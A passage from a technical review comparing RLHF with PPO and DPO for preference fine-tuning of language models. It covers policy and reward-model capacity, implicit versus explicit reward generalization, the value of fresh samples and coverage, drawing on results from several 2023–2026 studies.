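In the second row, RLHF uses the true rewards to find the best policy the model can represent. Raising $\theta$ to about 10 puts nearly all the probability on A and almost none on C. B loses probability too, but B is no better than A. DPO fits a single $\theta$ to all three comparisons. A positive $\theta$ improves the fit for A over C, but worsens it for B over C and for A against B, where people are indifferent. The best compromise is $\theta = 0$, so DPO stays at the reference policy however many pairs it gets.

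The third row shows the reverse case. The same conflict drives the weak reward model to $\phi = 0$, where it gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF stays at the reference policy. DPO does not use a separate reward model, and its unrestricted policy learns to split the probability between A and B.

When both classes are too weak but represent the same rewards, RLHF and DPO tie, for the same reason as before. If the classes differ, either method can do better, and the richer class does not always give the better result. Suppose the weak reward model were also restricted to $\phi \geq 1$. It would learn $\phi = 1$, which gives B the wrong reward, and the RLHF policy would concentrate on A and score 0.89, against 0.67 for DPO. The restriction makes the reward model less accurate overall but happens to improve the policy.

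Online DPO can sometimes do better than both. In the last row of the table, if the policy starts with a slight preference for A, it produces B less often, so its fresh pairs more often compare A with C. These pairs raise $\theta$ further, until it reaches about 10. But if the policy starts exactly uniform, $\theta$ doesn't change. Shi and colleagues also proved that in some cases with an adequate reward model and a weak policy, fresh samples don't improve on ordinary DPO.

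A weak policy can also end up worse than it started. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses the same three proportions but gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy's average reward is 1.00. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, which makes A more probable and B, the best response, less probable. With $\beta = 1$, the average reward falls to 0.85. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, it would rise to about 1.17. The labels are correct on average in both cases, so the difference comes from which responses the dataset compares.

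RLHF with an adequate reward model gets a reward of about 1.42 in either case. Its reward can't fall below the reference policy's if the reward model is correct and the optimization is exact. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so any policy that scores at least as high on the penalized objective must have at least as much reward.

### Freezing layers in GPT-2-large

To create the four conditions in a language model, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF used this scorer directly when the condition called for an adequate reward model; otherwise, they trained a weak one by freezing every layer except the last block and the output layer. They trained the whole model for an adequate policy and froze the first half of its blocks for a weak one. They used 10,000 prompts for training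 and repeated each experiment with three seeds.

RLHF did better with an adequate reward model and a weak policy, while DPO did better with the weak reward model, whether the policy was fully trained or weak. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead when both were weak to their reward model being the weaker of the two.

RLHF and DPO were expected to tie when both the reward model and the policy were adequate, but this result was less clear. RLHF's advantage over DPO grew as the researchers multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4. They trace this to DPO's loss, which approximates the penalized objective well only when rewards are small or the policy already fits them. The two methods can therefore differ when training stops, even if they have the same optimum.

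These results are weaker evidence about the reward model than about the policy. The experiments used an online version of DPO, which learned from the exact preference probabilities that the true scorer assigned to fresh pairs. In the weak-reward condition, RLHF had only a reward model trained on about 9,000 fixed pairs. DPO therefore had better information about the true reward and was not limited by a frozen reward model, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. The test of a weak policy is fairer because both methods used the true scorer. RLHF used a regression loss instead of PPO for stability, so the results provide little evidence about PPO's practical difficulties.

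### Three comparisons of DPO and PPO

Published findings on whether DPO or PPO works better changed within about a year. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed PPO. In one test, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and compared them in pairs, which gave 150,000 preference pairs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy.

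For summaries of Reddit posts, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature. People who compared the two directly chose DPO 58% of the time. DPO also led, 36% to 26%, on news articles, which neither policy had trained on. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model instead of training their own. They could not get it to beat an untuned base model, and they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO.

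Shi and colleagues suggest that DPO won because the reward model was weak, since it started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over the data. But a weak reward model can't explain the sentiment test, where PPO lost even with the true classifier as its reward. With a correct reward and exact optimization, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, whatever the capacity of the policy, so PPO must have stopped short of the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues offer a likelier reason, that PPO's updates are noisy unless it has a good estimate of the expected reward, which DPO doesn't need. A weak reward model could still have contributed to the result on summaries.

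In April 2024, Xu, Fu and colleagues reported the opposite in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 comparisons between assistant replies. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, scored PPO at 0.718 and DPO at 0.611. GPT-4 preferred PPO's reply in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

On SafeRLHF, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, compared with 95.8% of DPO's. PPO's responses were also more helpful, scoring 1.69 against −2.86 on a scale where zero is the score of an earlier public model. DPO's result took two extra steps that PPO did not use. When DPO started from a general instruction-following model, 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning on safe responses first raised this to 71.8%, and also removing pairs whose two responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%.

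The largest gaps were in programming, where test cases checked whether each program worked. Code Llama 34B had five attempts at each introductory problem in APPS, a collection of programming exercises. It solved 44.4% of them after training with PPO, 38.6% after SFT and 34.2% after an iterative version of DPO. On the harder CodeContests, with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 samples, it solved 22.4% after PPO, 15.2% after SFT and none after ordinary DPO.

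PPO's lead on APPS depended on tuning:

| Method on introductory APPS problems | Solved |
| --- | --- |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| + normalized advantages | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference policy | 44.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |

From the first row alone, a researcher would have ranked DPO far ahead of PPO. But on dialogue, even basic PPO scored 0.706, well above DPO, so the ranking there did not depend on these three changes.

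The capacity explanation is plausible for code, where the test cases are a nearly perfect reward. With such a reward and a policy too weak to represent the best programmer, RLHF should do at least as well as DPO. Shi and colleagues also count SafeRLHF as a case with a perfect reward, but PPO used a learned reward there. Capacity alone doesn't explain DPO's score of zero very well, because the SFT model, which solved 15.2%, belongs to the same policy class. The example from Gopalan and colleagues shows that a weak policy class can make DPO choose a policy worse than its starting point, but the DPO model in this case wrote meaningless fragments of code.

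Xu and colleagues give a different explanation, which applies even if the policy can represent any distribution. Suppose the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A beats B, and the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each and C zero. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability, so a policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes it, even though the dataset never compares C with anything. RLHF rules this policy out because the KL penalty for producing C is infinite. For CodeContests, DPO trained on programs supplied with the dataset, which may have been quite unlike the model's own, so little stopped the policy from drifting into text that the dataset did not cover.

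### Tülu 2 and the size of PPO's advantage

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) controlled the data more closely. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, and trained it with DPO and with PPO on the same five datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO's reward model was also a 13B model and was trained on the same pairs. They evaluated the resulting models on eleven benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table shows DPO's score first and PPO's second.

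| Preference data | Overall | Truthfulness | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StackExchange | 56.7 / 57.3 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 / 55.9 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 / 57.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 / 58.7 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

PPO scored higher overall than DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of data had a much larger effect. Training the model with DPO on 14 different datasets produced overall scores from 51.5 to 61.0.

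Which method did better also depended on the task. PPO beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed it by 2.5 in truthfulness. DPO was more truthful on four of the five datasets and PPO on UltraFeedback, so a study that used only UltraFeedback would not have shown the reversal. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where both methods made the model much less safe than before training. Across the other four datasets, PPO trailed by 0.2 points.

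Shi and colleagues cite this study as evidence that RLHF wins when it has a good reward model. Ivison and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the reward model while keeping the policy at 13B. With UltraFeedback, moving from a 13B to a 70B reward model raised the overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. PPO was already ahead of DPO with the 13B reward model.

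A more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy. Training the 13B reward model on a mixture of datasets raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models pick the better of two responses, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with it scored 61.6 overall, 0.6 points lower than the policy trained with the earlier reward model. One possible reason is that RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, while PPO keeps generating new ones and shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model rates highly.

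Changing only the prompts could reverse the order of DPO and PPO. Starting from Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO with a 70B reward model scored 65.8. When the researchers added mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training, its score fell to 58.9, below both DPO and the original SFT model at 61.3. Reasoning dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. The same change had lowered Tülu 2 13B's score by only 0.4 points. The reward model was trained only on UltraFeedback, so it may have been unreliable on the new prompts, but this doesn't explain why Llama 3's score fell so much more than Tülu 2's. Another possibility is that the settings, which came from the earlier experiments, were poorly tuned for Llama 3.

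### How well capacity explains the changing verdict

The four conditions are mathematically sound, but using them to explain these studies is an interpretation made after the results were known. None of the three studies measured whether its reward model could represent the true reward or whether its policy could represent the best policy. The explanation can therefore fit either result, since the reward model can be called weak if DPO wins and strong if PPO wins. Testing it would require a prediction made in advance, such as the reward model size at which PPO should overtake DPO. The closest evidence is the comparison of 13B and 70B reward models by Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO led at both sizes.

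The studies also differ in other ways that could change the order:

| Study | Reward for PPO | Tuning | Who led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Learned; true classifier in one test | Some for PPO, little for DPO | DPO |
| Xu and colleagues | Learned; test cases for code | Extensive for PPO | PPO |
| Ivison and colleagues | Learned, 13B or 70B | Shared settings across datasets | PPO overall, DPO on truthfulness |

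The two dialogue studies used the same HH-RLHF data and reached opposite conclusions, but only Xu and colleagues trained PPO themselves. Their result is therefore much better evidence about dialogue than the failure of one public model.

The effect of reward model size can also depend on tuning. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO's performance depended on $\beta$, and that PPO still worked well with the 70B reward model at lower values of $\beta$ than with the 13B one. A more reliable reward lets the policy move further from the reference before its outputs get worse. A comparison at a single $\beta$ can therefore understate the benefit of a larger reward model.

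PPO also trained on fresh samples in all three studies, while standard DPO did not. Xu and colleagues tested an iterative version of DPO that generates new responses, labels them with a learned reward model and trains again. On dialogue it scored 0.678, closing about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF it matched PPO's safety, at 99.9%, but remained far less helpful, at −2.96. On CodeContests it solved 3.2%, still well below SFT. Fresh samples seem to account for much of PPO's advantage in dialogue but little of it in programming.

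### What comparisons from 2025 and 2026 add

The newer work does more to isolate causes than to settle which method is better. Gopalan and colleagues used their analysis of weak policies to design AuxDPO, a correction to DPO. AuxDPO adds adjustable terms to the implicit rewards during training, but only in directions that would not change the RLHF policy when $\beta$ is large.

In their three-response example, DPO can only fit implicit rewards of $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0 to true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, so the result depends on which comparisons are most common. AuxDPO can add the same amount to the implicit rewards of A and B. If it adds 1.5, $\beta\theta = -0.5$ fits all three true rewards exactly. The policy then moves towards B, the best response, even if most pairs compare A with C. In tests on language models, AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences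 more often than DPO did. This suggests that misspecification harms DPO in practice, although the extra terms might also help for other reasons.

In a survey of work up to September 2025, Xiao and colleagues recommend DPO when computing resources are limited and preferences are clear-cut, and RLHF for open-ended tasks, long tasks and complex reasoning. The programming results fit this advice. But the average gain in reasoning on Tülu 2 is only 1.3 points, so a better preference dataset would often help more than a change of method.

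Swamy and colleagues gave online and offline training the same starting model, preference data and optimizer, which removed several differences between the earlier studies. Online training still did better, so PPO's tuning and a larger reward model cannot fully explain the advantage.

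## Explicit and implicit rewards on new tasks, and the value of fresh samples

The policy changes during online training, so the reward model has to score responses that differ from those in the preference pairs. Users also bring prompts that the pairs don't cover. An explicit reward model and a DPO policy's implicit reward can fit the same pairs equally well but rank these new responses differently. Which is more accurate depends on how the new data differ from the preference pairs.

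### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, counted how often the explicit and implicit rewards each scored the preferred response in a pair above the rejected one. They trained both rewards on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or conversations from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other preference datasets. They used three models, with three random seeds each. The table shows some of the accuracies, with the explicit reward first.

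| Model and training data | Same dataset | Other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B, HH-RLHF | 71.7 / 75.3 | 68.3 / 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 78.8 / 81.1 | 64.6 / 62.6 |
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 77.5 / 74.8 | 65.6 / 62.0 |
| Average of all nine combinations | 76.6 / 76.7 | 66.3 / 63.5 |

On the dataset they were trained on, the explicit and implicit rewards tied on average, and the explicit reward won 52% of the comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit reward won more than 90%. With Gemma 7B and HH-RLHF, the implicit reward led by 3.6 points on the training dataset, but the explicit reward led by 2.0 points on the others. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's shortfall on changed data averaged 3% and reached 7% at most.

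Other datasets usually differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using Gemma 2B. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers, and asked GPT-4 to judge them. The explicit reward did better than the implicit reward under both changes.

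The implicit reward sometimes did better. When Gemma 2B was trained on Chatbot Arena, for example, the implicit reward ranked pairs from Nectar, another chat dataset, slightly more accurately than the explicit reward (68.8% against 67.8%). When the model was trained on HH-RLHF instead, the explicit reward was 5 points more accurate on Nectar.

### Why the implicit reward depends on particular words

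Explicit and implicit rewards can share the same starting model, preference pairs and loss, and differ only in the last step of the computation. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the gap in accuracy to that step.

A language model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, $h$, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An explicit reward model adds a linear head, which is a single list of weights, and computes the reward as the weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. The implicit reward instead uses the model's existing output layer, which has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary and converts hidden representations into next-token probabilities.

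Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of some other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$. They assumed that training adjusts only the last layer. For the explicit reward,

$$\Delta r(x',y') \;\propto\; \big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The reward therefore rises if the new response resembles the winner more than the loser. The response's wording affects the reward only through $h$, so a paraphrase of the winner can raise the reward almost as much as the winner itself.

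The formula for the implicit reward compares every token of the new response with every token of the winner and the loser. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the winner, it multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the model's next-token distribution at the place where $b$ occurs, and $q$ is the distribution at the place where $a$ occurs.

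Suppose that in both places the model gives "sure" and "certainly" a probability of 40% each and spreads the rest over many other words. If the winner and the new response both contain "sure", $\rho$ is $1 - 0.8 + 0.32 = 0.52$, and the new response's reward rises. If the new response has "certainly" instead, $\rho$ is $-0.48$, and its reward falls. Probabilities sum to one, so making "sure" more likely takes probability from the alternatives, which are often its synonyms. Tokens in the loser have the opposite effect, so a paraphrase of a bad response can gain reward.

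Razin and colleagues proved that for single-token responses, DPO's implicit reward ranks two unseen answers correctly only 50% of the time, the same as guessing, however long training lasts. In this case, the DPO loss involves only the output weights of tokens that occur as responses in the training pairs. The weights of all other tokens never change, so the difference between the implicit rewards of two unseen answers stays at zero. An explicit reward can still rank these answers correctly if their hidden representations are well organized.

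Razin and colleagues showed the effect in longer responses with a small experiment. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement with a statement ("A truthful reply is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing. The choice of wording may have exaggerated the gap. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four disagreements in training, so an implicit reward that had learned to penalize that word would fail on them, though this would still be reliance on particular tokens.

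### New wording and new subjects give opposite rankings

Razin and colleagues then trained both rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. With three seeds per model, each test set gave 18 comparisons. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the test responses, and counted accuracies within one percentage point as a tie.

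| Test set | Accuracy, explicit / implicit | Explicit won | Tied | Implicit won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 / 64.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 / 57.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 / 61.6 | 72.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 / 61.2 | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0% |
| RewardBench math | 51.3 / 73.7 | 22.2% | 0% | 77.8% |
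| RewardMATH | 59.4 / 59.3 | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 / 83.0 | 0% | 27.8% | 72.2% |

The explicit reward was more accurate when only the wording or the language changed, but the implicit reward was as accurate or more so when the subject changed to math or code. Each test set has 200 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points and many individual wins are uncertain. The average gaps of 11 points on paraphrases and 22 on RewardBench math are much harder to attribute to chance.

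The ranking on RewardBench math reversed when the researchers changed the training data. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit reward scored 98.8% on RewardBench math and the implicit reward scored 51.5%. Math was now a familiar subject, and only the responses were new. On code, which was still a new subject, the implicit reward led again, 74.0% to 60.4%. A single test of generalization can therefore favor either reward, depending on the training data.

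The learning-dynamics argument predicts that the explicit reward should lead when the wording changes. It doesn't predict such a lead on a new subject, but it also doesn't explain why the implicit reward should do better there, and Razin and colleagues leave this open. They tested two other possible causes of the overall pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. Neither letting the explicit reward use the hidden representations of all tokens nor removing the reference policy from the implicit reward made much difference. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

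Lin and colleagues' results on math and code only partly agree. For Gemma 2B, they report accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, which consists of math and code. The first row below averages Razin and colleagues' two RewardBench results.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, small sample | 2,000 | 63% | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | 62% | 74% |
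| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 or more | 83% | 72% |

The implicit reward does better on the two smaller training sets, and the explicit reward does better on the two larger ones. This would fit the ranking switching between 22,000 and 100,000 pairs, but the datasets also differ in content and the two studies used different models. Varying the number of pairs within one dataset would test whether the ranking depends on size.

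The amount of data might also explain why the studies disagree about familiar data. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit reward led by 11 points after training on 2,000 pairs. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with the larger set, it led by less than 3 points with both Gemma models and tied with Mistral 7B. These results are consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that explicit rewards need fewer pairs.

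### What fresh samples add

The difference in accuracy carries over to the policies that developers train with these rewards. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, sampled eight fresh responses from it to each new prompt, and used a reward to pick the best and worst as a preference pair. They then ran DPO on these pairs and repeated the cycle. Most of the benefit of fresh samples depended on the reward that labeled them. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the win rate was 10.1% after ordinary DPO. Two rounds with explicit rewards raised it to 13.9%, while two rounds with implicit rewards raised it only to 11.1%.

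No person labeled any of the fresh responses. The reward model learned about people's preferences only from the original pairs, so its labels cannot contain more information about those preferences than the pairs did (the data-processing inequality). Even so, policies trained on fresh samples tend to be better.

Swamy and colleagues ran a series of controlled experiments to find out why. They used Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the task of summarizing Reddit posts. After SFT, one version of each model trained with DPO on up to 92,900 pairs that people had labeled. For the online version, they did the following:

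1. They trained an explicit reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model.
2. They drew 25 summaries of each post from the current policy.
3. They scored the summaries with the reward model and made the highest and the lowest into a new pair.
4. They trained the policy on the new pairs with DPO, using the same settings as before.

The two versions differed only in their training data. GPT-4o judged the summaries on 600 test posts, and online training led by 10 to 12 points. Online training drew its samples in one batch, so a single round of fresh data was enough to produce this lead.

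The new pairs also differ from the old ones in ways other than freshness. The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more in quality than the two summaries in a human comparison, and a reward model applies one standard, while human labelers may disagree. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all three changes.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several possible explanations:

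| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Online training takes more steps | Gave offline DPO a second pass over its data | Online training still led |
| GPT-4o favors online summaries | Measured the training objective directly | Online training still led |
| More samples make the best policy easier to find | Nearly tripled the number of fresh pairs | Almost no gain |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Used only pairs written by the SFT policy | A round of online training after DPO still helped |

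They rejected the idea that fresh samples have value of their own, because a known reward already determines the best policy, which one could in principle compute without sampling. By this argument, fresh samples are unnecessary given unlimited computation, but they could still help a real optimizer with a limited number of steps.

In the test with pairs written by the SFT policy, online training that started from that same policy only matched offline DPO, which complicates their conclusion. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both versions learned from the same policy's responses and differed mainly in who labeled them. But the result suggests that much of online training's usual advantage comes from training on responses the current policy would produce, whether or not they are new.

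Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward without a reference policy. The explicit reward fitted held-out pairs best and DPO's implicit reward fitted them worst. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many summaries. The explicit reward's advantage was already present on familiar data, so another explanation, that explicit rewards generalize better to unfamiliar responses, could not be its original cause.

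### The generation-verification gap

Their preferred explanation starts from the generation-verification gap. In a maze, a reward model only has to recognize paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to represent the right direction at every junction. Similarly, a reader may be able to recognize a good summary without being able to write one.

Swamy and colleagues argue that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. The reward model therefore learns a fairly simple reward, and online training optimizes the policy for that reward. This effectively limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more preference pairs to find an equally good one.

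This difference is consistent with the formula that converts a policy into an implicit reward. Computing the reward from the policy takes only a logarithm, but the reverse requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, because the policy has to account for the value of everything that may come later in the response, as in Shi and colleagues' two-token example.

To check that summarization has such a gap, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that the reward is simple, but it is indirect evidence about how hard the policy is to learn.

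If the account is right, online training should lose its advantage on tasks where generating is about as easy as verifying. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks.

One task was to summarize each post in two words, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. With so few tokens, the policy has little to plan ahead for. GPT-4o wrote and labeled the training pairs. A round of online training raised the win rate by only about 1 percentage point over offline DPO. With 6,000 test posts, the standard error of one win rate is about 0.6 points, so this is close to a tie.

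The other experiment made the reward more complicated. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the generated one, in the same order. A reward model that computed it would need to contain the reference summary for every post, and a policy with that information could copy it out. With this reward, online training gave no improvement over offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO improved the score slightly, so the policy had not already reached the maximum score.

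Both results match what Swamy and colleagues had predicted from their account. But each task also changed something else. For ROUGE-L, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 samples from the SFT policy, so offline DPO had the kind of data that usually only online training gets. For two-word summaries, the 25 fresh samples may have been nearly identical, because the researchers sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model repeat its most probable answers. The reward model would then have had few differences to rank them by. Both tests also started online training from the DPO policy, whereas the runs that produced the lead of 10 to 12 points started from the SFT policy.

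The effect of dataset size is less informative. The lead stayed at 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the pairs. Their account predicts that the lead disappears with unlimited pairs, so they conclude that summarization needs far more pairs than the dataset contains. That may be true, but their account fits both a constant lead and a shrinking one, so either result would give it little support. The experiment, which used a round of online DPO as the second stage of RLHF, is still one of the closest tests of the crossing that Nika and colleagues calculated, and there was no sign of that crossing.

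The size of the gap may depend on the data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments with invented facts in which models recognized correct answers better than they produced them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. It also cites one study that found no gap with Qwen-2 on a set of factual questions, and another in which models were better at generating answers than verifying them on a different kind of task. If the gap causes the online lead, that lead should change with exposure in the same way. Checking whether it does would test the explanation more rigorously than two specially built tasks.

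### Verifying without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues dispute one part of this account. They proved that a model's implicit reward can be accurate without the model first becoming good at generating text.

To see why, suppose we multiply the reference policy's probability of every correct response by the same factor, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a factor of 148, the implicit reward of every correct response exceeds that of every incorrect one by $0.1 \times \log 148 = 0.5$. But if the reference policy produced a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy does so only about once in seven million. In general, achieving a margin of $\delta$ never requires the probability of a correct response to grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

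They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard in large networks. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward 98.0%. The researchers also had the model with the implicit reward generate a route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none was correct.

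| Question | Swamy and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why is the explicit reward often more accurate on held-out pairs? | The implicit reward has to represent the harder task of generating | The implicit reward relies on particular tokens and need not learn to generate |
| Why does online training give a better policy? | It searches only among policies that suit a simple reward | The gap may be a cause, and reliance on tokens may be another |

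The proof and the experiment address the first question by refuting the argument that an implicit reward must be less accurate because generating is harder than verifying. They leave the second question open, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. In the experiment, the model trained with DPO judged routes almost perfectly but couldn't write a single correct one.

The theorem proves only that an accurate implicit reward can exist without a good generator, not that training will usually find such a reward. Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how many pairs each reward needs in practice, and one synthetic task with short answers can't settle that for ordinary text.

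Two-word summaries provide some evidence on the second question. If reliance on particular tokens were the main reason for the online lead, the lead should persist in short responses, since Razin and colleagues' theorem about unseen tokens applies to single-token responses. Instead, the lead almost disappeared, which the generation-verification gap explains more easily. This evidence is weak, though, because the task also changed in other ways.

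### Coverage of the possible responses

A further explanation concerns which responses the training data cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that DPO needs much broader coverage than online RLHF to be sure of reaching the best policy. They assumed that the training responses came from the reference policy. The condition for DPO, called global coverage, is that there is some constant $C$ such that

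$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt, every response and every policy } \pi$$

"Every policy" includes one that always gives the same response, however strange, so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 50 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses, so $C$ must be at least that large. With $C$ this large, the condition can hold without guaranteeing anything useful.

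Online RLHF needs only local coverage, meaning that the same ratio has to be reasonably small only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The difference comes from the KL penalty, which can only be measured with samples from the current policy. Online RLHF draws these samples, so it can correct the policy when it drifts. DPO doesn't check the policy's responses outside the dataset, and Song and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference can be infinite.

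Xu and colleagues gave an example of the same failure, in which DPO moves probability to a response that no preference pair contains. They assumed that people always prefer one response to the other and that the learned reward can be wrong by any amount. Song and colleagues showed that DPO can fail without these assumptions.

Local coverage is not guaranteed either. A policy can have a KL divergence below 1 from the reference policy and still give a response a probability of 10%, about 22,000 times the probability under the reference policy. If the reward model is wrong about that response, online RLHF will perform worse too.

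Song and colleagues used their analysis to design HyPO, which trains on the fixed pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh, unlabeled samples only to measure the KL penalty. It did better than DPO on summarization and general chat benchmarks, and it stayed closer to the reference policy in summarization. Since the fresh samples had no labels, their benefit must have come from keeping the policy close to the reference.

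Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but argue that it can't be the whole explanation. Adding such a penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap with online methods, and SimPO performs well without any reference policy. They also point out that online training still did better in their own experiments, where both versions used the same form of regularization. That last argument is weaker, because DPO's regularization acts through the responses in its data, so replacing those responses with the policy's own also changes where the regularization has an effect.

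Fresh samples also have a coverage problem, because a policy can learn only from what it writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as better than fixed pairs at exposing ranking errors, but limited by what the model produces. The model that never wrote a correct Hamiltonian cycle in 1,200 attempts is an extreme case, since even a perfect reward would have had no correct route to reinforce.

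A newer experiment suggests that the samples need not be fresh. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, trained Llama 3 8B to follow instructions with DPO, KTO and GRPO. Online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those of offline versions. The gap disappeared when the researchers kept the same offline data but changed the offline versions to regularly replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy and limit how much each token's probability ratio could affect the update. In mathematics, a modified GRPO could draw new samples up to 64 times less often without losing accuracy.

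Liu and colleagues found that this works only if the offline responses are fairly probable under the reference policy at the start of training. This condition is close to the one in Song and colleagues' argument, and it fits Swamy and colleagues' result that offline DPO caught up when its pairs came from the SFT policy. It is harder to reconcile with the view that getting the full benefit requires training a policy in two stages, with an explicit reward first.

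Liu and colleagues explain their method with prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge the probabilities of gains and losses. They assume, but did not measure, that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's responses in the same way they misjudge those of monetary outcomes. The performance of the modified methods doesn't depend on that assumption, and more stable updates, for example, could also explain it.

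## Reranking against fine-tuning: training data, number of samples and cost

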